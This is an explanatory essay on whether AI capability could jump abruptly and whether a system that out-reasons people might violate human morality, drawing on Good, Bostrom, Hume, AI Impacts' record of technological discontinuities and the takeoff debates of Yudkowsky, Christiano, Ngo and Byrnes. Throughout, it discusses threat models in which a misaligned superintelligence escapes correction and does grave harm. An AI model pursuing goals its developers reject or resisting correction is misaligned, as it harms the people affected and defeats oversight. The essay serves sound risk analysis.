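# Abrupt jumps in AI capability and the risk of systems that out-reason people but violate human morality

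## The argument and the terms it uses

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often combine two claims. The first is that AI capability could rise so abruptly that it produces systems different in kind from earlier ones. The second is that a system that reasons better than people may still act against human morality, meaning the norms most people share, such as those against killing, coercing and deceiving. Either claim could be true without the other. Together they describe the danger that people will face a system too capable to stop, with goals they would reject, before they have had practice with weaker systems of the same sort.

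The pairing of these two claims goes back to the 1950s. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His advice assumes that intelligence alone would not give them that aim.

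Good's better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the first one would be the last invention people need ever make. Good added a condition that quotations of the passage often omit, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast, but his argument doesn't depend on a date.

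### The argument in five steps

1. AI capability may jump.
2. The resulting system may reason better than people.
3. Better reasoning does not guarantee moral goals.
4. A jump leaves little chance to notice bad goals and correct them.
5. So such a system may do grave harm.

The conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3. If AI never out-reasoned people, people could probably contain a system with bad goals, roughly as they contain human criminals. If better reasoning guaranteed moral goals, a jump in capability would be welcome because it would produce a more moral agent sooner.

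Premises 1 and 4 together only raise the probability of harm. A system that gradually passed human ability over forty years, with bad goals that nobody fixed, could do as much damage as one that passed it suddenly. *Superintelligence*, a short essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), treats the arrival of machines smarter than people as pivotal whether it happens abruptly or gradually. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* names two outcomes that arguably do require a jump: a single party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and a single deployment on which everything depends.

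One way to see the division of labor is to write the risk as a rough product:

P(harm) ≈ P(system out-reasons people) × P(its goals are bad, given that) × P(nobody corrects them in time, given both)

Premise 4 affects the last factor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that gradual progress leaves a one-in-ten chance that nobody corrects the bad goals in time, and a jump raises it to one in two. The total risk then rises fivefold if the other factors stay the same. But if the middle factor is close to zero, the total risk is still very small after that increase, and the argument fails however strong the evidence about jumps is.

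Premise 3 is also weaker than it can sound. "Does not guarantee" establishes that bad goals are possible, but not how often they occur, which depends on what developers' training methods produce. The failure is usually called misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or the people affected did not intend and would reject. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that somebody will give the system access to money, networks or willing helpers, or that the system will find a way to get it, because even a superb reasoner can do only limited harm without such access.

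### What "qualitative change" can mean

People who say that AI will change qualitatively may have any of three different things in mind.

**A jump on a measure.** A discontinuity, or jump, is an advance that puts a measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same advance. If a village's internet connection has long gained 2 megabits per second a year, and a new fiber line adds 100 in an afternoon, that is a fifty-year jump. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the size is the logarithm of the factor by which it leaps, divided by the logarithm of its annual growth factor. An eightfold leap is therefore a three-year jump if the quantity was already doubling every year, but a jump of about 43 years if it was growing at 5 percent a year.

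A child who could not ride a bicycle on Monday but can by Friday has gained **an ability that was absent before**, rather than improved one she already had.

**A smooth rise that crosses a threshold** can have an abrupt effect. For example, a bath filling at a constant rate starts to wet the floor only when the water reaches the rim.

Each of these can easily occur without the others. In the bath example, there is a new consequence without a jump or a new ability. The child's progress might look smooth to someone timing how long she stayed upright on each attempt. So a finding that AI progress follows a steady trend on some benchmark would be evidence against a jump on that measure, but a threshold could still lie just ahead. Premise 1 is about a jump, but premise 4 is plausible partly because people would be surprised, and a steady rise can also surprise people if nobody knows where the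 threshold is.

### Faster, more numerous, or smarter

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes types of superintelligence by how they surpass humans.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. The simplest case would be a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. These figures compare components, so they are limited evidence of how fast a mind built from them would think.

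A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on problems with parts that different workers can solve and check separately. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The benefit of having so many is open to doubt. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, one participant objected that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna but not a thousand Mozarts, because a field can notice and absorb only a limited amount of work. Others attributed the shortage to earlier generations having already made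 the easy discoveries.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that the notion is murky and explains it by comparison with animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-organized societies, but none of them has the complex language or long-range planning found even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Something in the architecture of the human brain makes the difference. Narrow deficits such as congenital amusia also suggest that architecture matters. People with amusia cannot recognize a simple tune but are otherwise normal, so ordinary musical perception must depend on specialized circuitry as well as general brainpower. There may therefore be talents that no human has but another system could. A quality superintelligence would surpass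 people in intelligence by at least as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

Only quality superintelligence is a difference in kind. The reading-group guide compares a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Speed and numbers produce more of the thinking people can already do, while quality adds thinking they cannot do, which is the bicycle sense of qualitative change. A skeptic can reply, correctly in principle, that a person with enough paper and patience could work through any computation step by step, so a "smarter" machine is just a very fast one. Bostrom's claim is about practice. He argues that some problems have so many interlocking parts, with no intermediate steps that anyone can check, that no crowd of ordinary minds could solve them, and perhaps no fast mind could either.

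The distinction between these forms matters less for danger than it may seem to, because premise 2 requires only better reasoning than people's, which enough speed or numbers could supply. Each form could also eventually build the other two. Growth in numbers has transformed the world before, without better brains. World population has risen at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and on that basis alone Bostrom suggests that present-day humanity approaches collective superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

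### Breaks, rates and calendar time

"Fast" AI progress can also mean three different things. A *break in trend* is a departure from the previous curve. A *fast rate* is a steep curve, whether or not it was always steep. A *short calendar time* means that few months pass between two points, which depends on both the rate and the distance between the points. Progress can be fast without a break in trend, as when a measure doubles every month for ten years. It can also break from its trend and still be slow, as when a craft improves by a tenth over a decade after centuries without change.

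Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a "moderate" takeoff in which the best systems are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 but far smarter than Einstein in 2066. A fast takeoff might take only days. Either could continue the earlier trend or break from it, depending on how capability was growing before.

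These differences have practical consequences for premise 4. A break in the trend makes extrapolated forecasts wrong, while a short calendar time leaves legislatures and safety researchers too little time to respond, even if they saw the change coming. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a dispute between two AI theorists, says that gradual progress would let developers test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board, while sudden progress would give little warning. Gradual progress also has risks, because many competing companies and states would shape the outcome and none would control it. People may also get used to slow change and stop reacting to it, whereas an early, visible jump would have alerted them. However, smooth progress should mean that other AI systems are nearly as capable as the leading one and could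 help to study or restrain it.

It is also often unclear whether the jump leads to highly capable AI or starts from it. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated two hypotheses that writers had often discussed as one. *Sudden emergence* is a jump from mostly inconsequential AI to highly capable AI. *Explosive aftermath* is a sudden acceleration that begins after highly capable AI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the former as a discontinuity to artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than from it, and notes that people who say "hard takeoff" often leave unclear which they mean. AGI is roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. The best-known route to an explosive aftermath is Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and so compresses years of progress into months or less.

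Sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath could each happen without the other, and each would undermine a different safeguard. If highly capable AI emerged suddenly but without an explosive aftermath, developers would have had no practice with similar systems, but they would have time to study it, provided that it had done nothing irreversible. Gradual emergence followed by an explosive aftermath would give them years of experience with weaker systems, but perhaps only months to find out whether what they had learned still applied.

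### Reasoning and what it serves

In this argument, "intelligence" means instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to a given end. This is narrower than what people usually mean when they praise someone as intelligent. A burglar who studies the guards' routine and picks the right night has plenty of this skill. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and it wants everything else as a means to that goal.

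The separation comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He was attacking the view that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that reason deserves to win. Mattey's notes on the section trace this view back at least to Plato and the Stoics. Hume used "reason" to mean the judgment of truth and falsehood, and argued that such judgments concern either abstract relations, as in arithmetic, or causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. He uses the sum to work out how, but it would not move him to act if he wanted nothing. Hume concluded that since reason cannot produce an impulse by itself, it cannot oppose one either. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," he wrote, and he held that it is not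 contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

Hume allowed two ways in which a desire can be unreasonable: it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person has chosen means that will not achieve the end. Better reasoning can therefore change much of what an agent does, as when someone learns that a fruit tastes foul and stops wanting it. On Hume's account, though, reasoning cannot supply the final goal. It only seems to, because calm desires such as benevolence and kindness to children cause so little inner disturbance that people mistake them for reason. If he was right, the decency of thoughtful people is weak evidence about thoughtful machines, which may not share those desires. If Plato's side was right, premise 3 is doubtful. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the modern descendant of Hume's view, holds that more or less any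 level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

Wisdom is good judgment about what matters and about the limits of one's own knowledge. Whether a superintelligence must be wise depends partly on how superintelligence is defined, and Bostrom's own definition has changed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it to include "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", which makes an unwise superintelligence a contradiction. His 2014 book leaves wisdom out of the definition. There he describes wisdom as getting the important things approximately right, and imagines an organization that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, yet neglects precautions against existential risk and collapses after a short burst of growth. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025),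 which criticizes confused terminology, still gives Bostrom's definition with general wisdom included. Readers who use that older definition will find premise 3 close to false by definition.

"Human morality" here means the shared norms against killing, coercing and deceiving. These norms may not match moral truth, if there is such a thing, and majorities in the past accepted slavery. A system could therefore violate human morality because it doesn't care about right and wrong, or because it has reached a moral conclusion that most people reject, and its victims might not be able to tell which.

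## How often technologies have advanced by jumps

The argument's first premise is that AI capability may jump. If other technologies have often jumped, that is some reason to expect AI to do the same, but if they hardly ever have, anyone who predicts a jump needs a reason specific to AI. The largest collection of evidence on this is probably *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts.

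### Finding and measuring jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts asked for examples of abrupt technological progress on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions and left many out because they could not find data. For each case they kept, they chose one or more measures of progress. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they looked for records of how many pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day.

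For each data point, they then worked out where the earlier trend would have led. They assumed progress had been linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless it was very clearly something else, and in doubtful cases they leaned toward exponential. To measure a jump, they took the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress and subtracted the years since the previous data point. In AI Impacts' own example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so this is a 95-year jump. Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once shows no jump.

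A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of at least 100 years as *large*. A jump is *robust* if a researcher judged, without a statistical test, that it clearly departed from an established trend. This criterion is meant to exclude cases where the earlier data are too sparse or noisy to show a reliable trend. For example, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear as jumps of over a thousand years each, but gaps in the records could easily explain both.

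The investigation covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
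| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
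| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of AI Impacts' published numbers are inconsistent. Grace (2020) gives 37 trends at the start of *Discontinuous progress in history* and 38 at the end. She counts eight and eleven jumps in the two measures of warship size, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lists eleven and six. Grace expected small errors of this kind, but wrote that she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

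### Nuclear weapons and the choice of trend

The nuclear case shows how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the weight of TNT equivalent to one unit of weight of that explosive. According to Grace, the factor for chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. In 1945, nuclear weapons had a factor of about 4,500.

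If the old trend was linear, explosives were gaining 1.5 points per thousand years. At that rate, the leap from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 3 million years.

Explosives had become four times as powerful in a thousand years, which means their power doubled every 500 years if the trend was exponential. The jump from 2 to 4,500 is a factor of 2,250, or about 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at that rate.

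The same data therefore give two answers that differ by a factor of more than 500. AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000 years also assumes an exponential trend, and small changes to the endpoints are enough to explain the gap. For example, if the climb ran from the year 800 to 1942 and ended at 1.8 instead of 2, the same calculation gives almost exactly 7,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* adds that a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives over 3,000 years. So nuclear weapons were a large jump on any of these trends, though the exact number of years deserves little weight.

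Whether the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, counts as a large jump depends on the trend it is compared with. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward infinity at a finite date (here the late 1860s). AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used British warships as a stand-in, and their growth was closer to a hyperbola. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere's independent study of some of the same history, put the jump at 41 years, because nobody built a longer ship until 1899. Sempere found that the choice of trend also matters for the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally. Sempere preferred the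 second measure because the first trend would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

Whether a technology seems to have jumped also depends on the measure. AI Impacts estimated that an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it shows no leap in explosive power per dollar. People who expect smooth progress can point to this. However, the damage a single aircraft could do jumped in 1945, when one could destroy a city, and that would have mattered more to anyone planning a city's defenses.

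Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guessed that physics explained why the leap in explosive power was so great. Matter stores roughly a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy by weight, and no fuel falls between the two. Engineers therefore could not have built up gradually through explosives fifty and then five hundred times as strong as TNT.

### Steady gains that appear as a jump

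Other events in the table did not follow such a gap. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, and passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) lists this as a jump of 351 years in one place and 352 in another.

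Aircraft had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' first airplane could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace calculated that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships and would not have counted as a jump. But a crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles, and early planes flew a few hundred feet. Planes therefore gained speed for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. Once they had enough range, the first crossing added all those gains to the record in one day.

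The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, did the same to the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its launch speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its maximum range is v²/g, where v is launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must launch at about 5 kilometers a second, with a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* flew at 288 knots. A missile with a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots would not have been a hundred-year jump, but it would have landed within 300 kilometers of its launch site. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic in 1957 therefore had to be a large jump in speed.

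People could have forecast this jump by tracking rockets, whose speed was rising faster than that of planes. If they knew how fast a rocket had to go to reach intercontinental range, they could have estimated when that would happen. The Atlantic record alone would not have shown that a jump was coming. Grace points out that the jump was not inevitable, since planes might have improved as quickly as rockets did, or rockets might have come later.

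People who forecast AI have many trends to follow, but they do not know where the thresholds are. For example, nobody knows what score on what test means that a system can run a research program without help. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Historians who later find the right measure will draw a smooth curve through both years.

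### What the record implies for AI

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers treat this figure as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because they looked for abrupt progress and people sent them cases that looked abrupt. The figure is not the chance that AI will have a jump.

Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged each one after reading about it, mostly on Wikipedia. A comment under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* reproduces his verdicts, which include a small jump for candles, after a machine of 1834 made continuous production possible, and "probably not" for bladed weapons. He thought that 19 of the fifty had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called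 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the fifty. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him 4 in 50, and he rounded this to about 10 percent. The guess looks reasonable, because AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But Sempere's verdicts are one person's quick impressions, and he suspected that his interest in jumps led him to see too many.

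The percentage of technologies that have jumped also doesn't show when a jump would come. AI Impacts' trends had an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would make the chance for any one trend about 2 percent over twenty years. That probably understates the chance in a fast-moving field, because some of the trends include thousands of years in which little happened. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. This figure is better for estimating whether a particular AI milestone will arrive by a jump, though the way the cases were chosen inflates it too. For AI itself, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30 percent chance that it is the kind of technology that jumps and, if it is, a 2 percent chance of a jump each year. Over twenty years that comes to 0.3 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 10 percent. He raised the estimate partly because he thought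 the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump, and he admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment.

Measuring jumps in years also complicates the comparison with AI. The leap to nuclear weapons was a 2,250-fold improvement on a measure that had doubled every 500 years. On a measure that already doubled every year, the same leap would be a jump of about eleven years, barely enough to count as moderate. A fast-moving field could therefore change as drastically as explosives did between TNT and the atomic bomb without producing a "large" jump, so a low base rate for hundred-year jumps is weak reassurance about AI.

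On the other hand, many large jumps made little difference. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and seems to have been built mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it a good idea. Its holds were never full, it lost money for years, and its most useful work was laying the second transatlantic telegraph cable. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, far above the 4.5 miles or so that a balloon had reached in 1803, but the shells were small and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Conversely, penicillin produced no abrupt drop in American deaths from syphilis, and the printing press produced no robust jump in the number of books, though book production afterwards doubled every 43 years instead of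 every 104.

AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in other trends. It found none in the three measures that came closest to the overall value of a technology, although those were also the hardest to measure. One rich enthusiast can cause a jump by building a ship that nobody needs, but when many competitors want the same improvement, they tend to take each small gain as soon as it becomes available. Transatlantic liners competed for a speed title, and their progress was mostly incremental. Companies compete hard over the general capability of AI, so by this reasoning it should advance more smoothly. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since a sudden investment of about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) went into the measure that jumped.

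Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the jump of 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, progress would speed up after a jump, leaving people less time to study the new system before the next ones arrive.

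The hardest question is which of these technologies AI resembles. The closest relatives in the collection are computer chess and image recognition. Neither had a jump of more than ten years, but two trends are very little evidence, and the image recognition record covers only three years of a contest. If AI advances mainly by making existing systems larger, it resembles ships and buildings, whose size depended on what someone was willing to pay for. If it must reach some minimum reliability or independence before its other skills are much use, it resembles the planes of 1919. The nuclear comparison fits only if there is a gap between weaker and stronger kinds of intelligence, and the history of explosives cannot show whether that gap exists.

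## Why intelligence might be an exception

People who believe in a gap between weaker and stronger kinds of intelligence argue from human evolution, from how the brain works, and from what happens when machines overtake people. AI Impacts reviewed these arguments and found none strong enough to raise the chance of a large jump above the very low base rate for technology in general. It still called the question open and listed evidence that would change its conclusion. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced the review more tentatively. She didn't find any of the arguments compelling yet, but she thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject did expect a sudden takeoff.

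### From chimpanzee to human

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent by the standards of animal evolution. Since then, the human line has developed language, mathematics and spaceships. If such a small evolutionary change could have such large effects, a small change made by AI developers might too.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds a comparison that seems to strengthen the case. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who took over the world. AI systems also grow in steps. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as GPT-2. Perhaps most such steps bring modest gains and one brings a transformation. The essay also includes a calculation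 that it describes as forced. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the roughly seventy years of AI research, seven million years correspond to about one year.

The best-known reply is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Evolution selected chimpanzees for fitness in their own way of life, and science and the sharing of knowledge contributed very little to that. Evolution could therefore leave simple improvements in those abilities unmade for millions of years. When circumstances changed and the abilities began to increase fitness, evolution improved them quickly. Fitness may have risen smoothly the whole time, while the power to dominate the planet jumped.

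Developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and select for usefulness at every step. If a simple change would make a system ten times as useful, someone will probably make it early, while the system is still weak. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that keeps designing better products but has forgotten to hire a sales department. When it finally hires one, its sales jump, but only because it had neglected profit until then. AI Impacts makes the same reply and adds that if someone selected for human-like success from the start, they could probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable.

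The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He pointed out that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. He concluded that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design brings a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance. Christiano had shown that AI development differs from evolution, but Yudkowsky thought he then relied on an intuition that progress is smooth, without working out how much capability a given improvement in design should produce.

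Yudkowsky is right that the human case proves such a change is possible, but it doesn't prove that developers will come upon it as suddenly as evolution did. The two men are closer on this point than they sound. Christiano expects general intelligence to appear first in systems weaker than people, because developers will spend heavily to get it early. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but added that somebody might then give the system a hundred times more computing power, so the weak stage would be much shorter than Christiano supposes. They disagree about how long the world has between a weakly general system and a very powerful one, which we cannot determine from the fossil record.

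*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, questions whether developers are so different from evolution. Developers may also overlook simple improvements. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also rely on a training process to adjust a modern system, rather than designing its abilities by hand. They often don't understand the adjustments, and they may not know how to specify the ability they want. If they train on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skill carries over to others, they are doing something much like what evolution did.

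Growing computing power could make it matter more when researchers overlook an idea. Suppose an idea is worth more the more hardware it runs on. If researchers find it ten years late, they will apply it to far more hardware than if they had found it on time, and the gain will arrive all at once. But if ideas and hardware can substitute for each other, steadily cheaper hardware smooths progress out. Ngo suspected that AI research had moved from the second case toward the first, but he was very unsure.

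Christiano's reply allows for mistakes by developers, as long as they keep choosing between systems by how useful they are, which evolution did not do. Oversights can build up into a large jump only if every competitor shares them. That has happened, as the neglect of neural networks shows, but it seems less likely now that so many well-funded groups are looking for them. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

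### Culture or better brains

Chimpanzees and humans may also differ less as individuals than the comparison assumes. People can tell each other what they have learned, so each generation starts with the discoveries of earlier ones. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether people succeed because individual humans are vastly more intelligent than apes or because innovations such as language make human groups vastly more intelligent. If culture explains most of the difference, the spaceships are weak evidence of what a modest improvement in one brain can do.

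However, culture could have a threshold of its own. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill passes from one learner to the next until somebody gets it wrong. The average number of attempts in the chain, counting the failed one, is

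1 / (1 − *p*)

This gives 10 attempts when learners copy correctly 90 percent of the time, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Small gains in memory or attention could therefore have little effect for a long time and then suddenly let knowledge accumulate.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals never developed advanced culture. He gave a 40 percent chance that the main reason is that culture isn't much use until a species has near-human general and social skills, and 15 percent that it is too complex for such species to acquire. Either would suggest a real threshold. He gave 45 percent to the explanation that fits Christiano's view, that culture would have been useful but evolution failed to select for it. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and its benefits go largely to the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals. But altruism faces the same obstacle,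 and chimpanzees do help one another. Ngo called his percentages very rough, and the split between a threshold and Christiano's view is close to even, at 55 to 45.

The culture explanation is less reassuring for AI than it first appears. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may already have taken the step that chimpanzees never took, which favors smooth progress from here. But computers copy files almost perfectly, so if AI systems began to discover skills and add them to a common store, they would start with *p* very close to 1, where the chains are longest.

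AI Impacts would take the evolutionary argument more seriously if individual people turned out to be far better than apes on specific cognitive measures, especially ones that evolution was plausibly selecting for. It would also want evidence that this superiority, rather than the sharing of innovations, explains human success.

### More hardware, or one missing idea

The argument from brain size is a more specific version of the chimpanzee argument. If humans differ from their relatives mainly in having bigger brains, ability must rise very steeply with brain size. Brain size also seems to correlate with intelligence among people, and apparently modest differences in intelligence go with large differences in a few important skills, such as devising new theories in physics. Computer hardware can vary in size much more than skulls allow brains to.

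AI Impacts replies that if more hardware brings outsized gains for its price, developers will already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reach any given level of ability. The AI industry has mostly behaved this way, spending more on computing with each generation of models. Hardware could still produce a jump if developers suddenly became able to use it well, for example by discovering a better algorithm. AI Impacts would like quantitative data on how human brain size relates to intelligence and to particular skills.

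Intelligence might be an exception if it depends on one simple algorithm. Researchers tend to find simple things in a few steps, and if the algorithm is also very valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. People who think intelligence is simple point out that evolution found it fairly quickly, or that the kinds of thinking needed for the board game Go may be nearly enough for many other intellectual tasks. Others think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the algorithm and needs only adjustment and more hardware. If so, discovering the algorithm will not cause a future jump.

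AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions did tend to cause jumps that the historical search had missed.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restated the case in two posts called "Foom and Doom" ("foom" is slang for an extremely abrupt takeoff). In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, he argued that language models will not scale to superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain will. He believes this way of learning has a fairly simple core, located in the cortex. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who needs to do industrial design can learn it without anybody re-engineering the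 brain. A single AI design could be equally flexible.

Byrnes's boldest prediction is that once the new approach does anything impressive that existing methods can't, developers will need very little further work to reach superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which, by his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Even at the top of his range, a team of thirty could finish the work in a year, possibly without outsiders noticing.

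He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is money to be made. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. But he argues that the new approach would take off gradually only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive things while keeping it well short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. Researchers who got stuck on a detail could look it up in 100,000 or so neuroscience papers.

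A critic commenting on the post proposed efficiency as a bottleneck. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and researchers would need time to close that gap. Somebody with a large data center should have a system that could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, so that it joined the old trend gradually. The critic added that a short guide could also explain the core of a modern language model, yet building today's models took many years.

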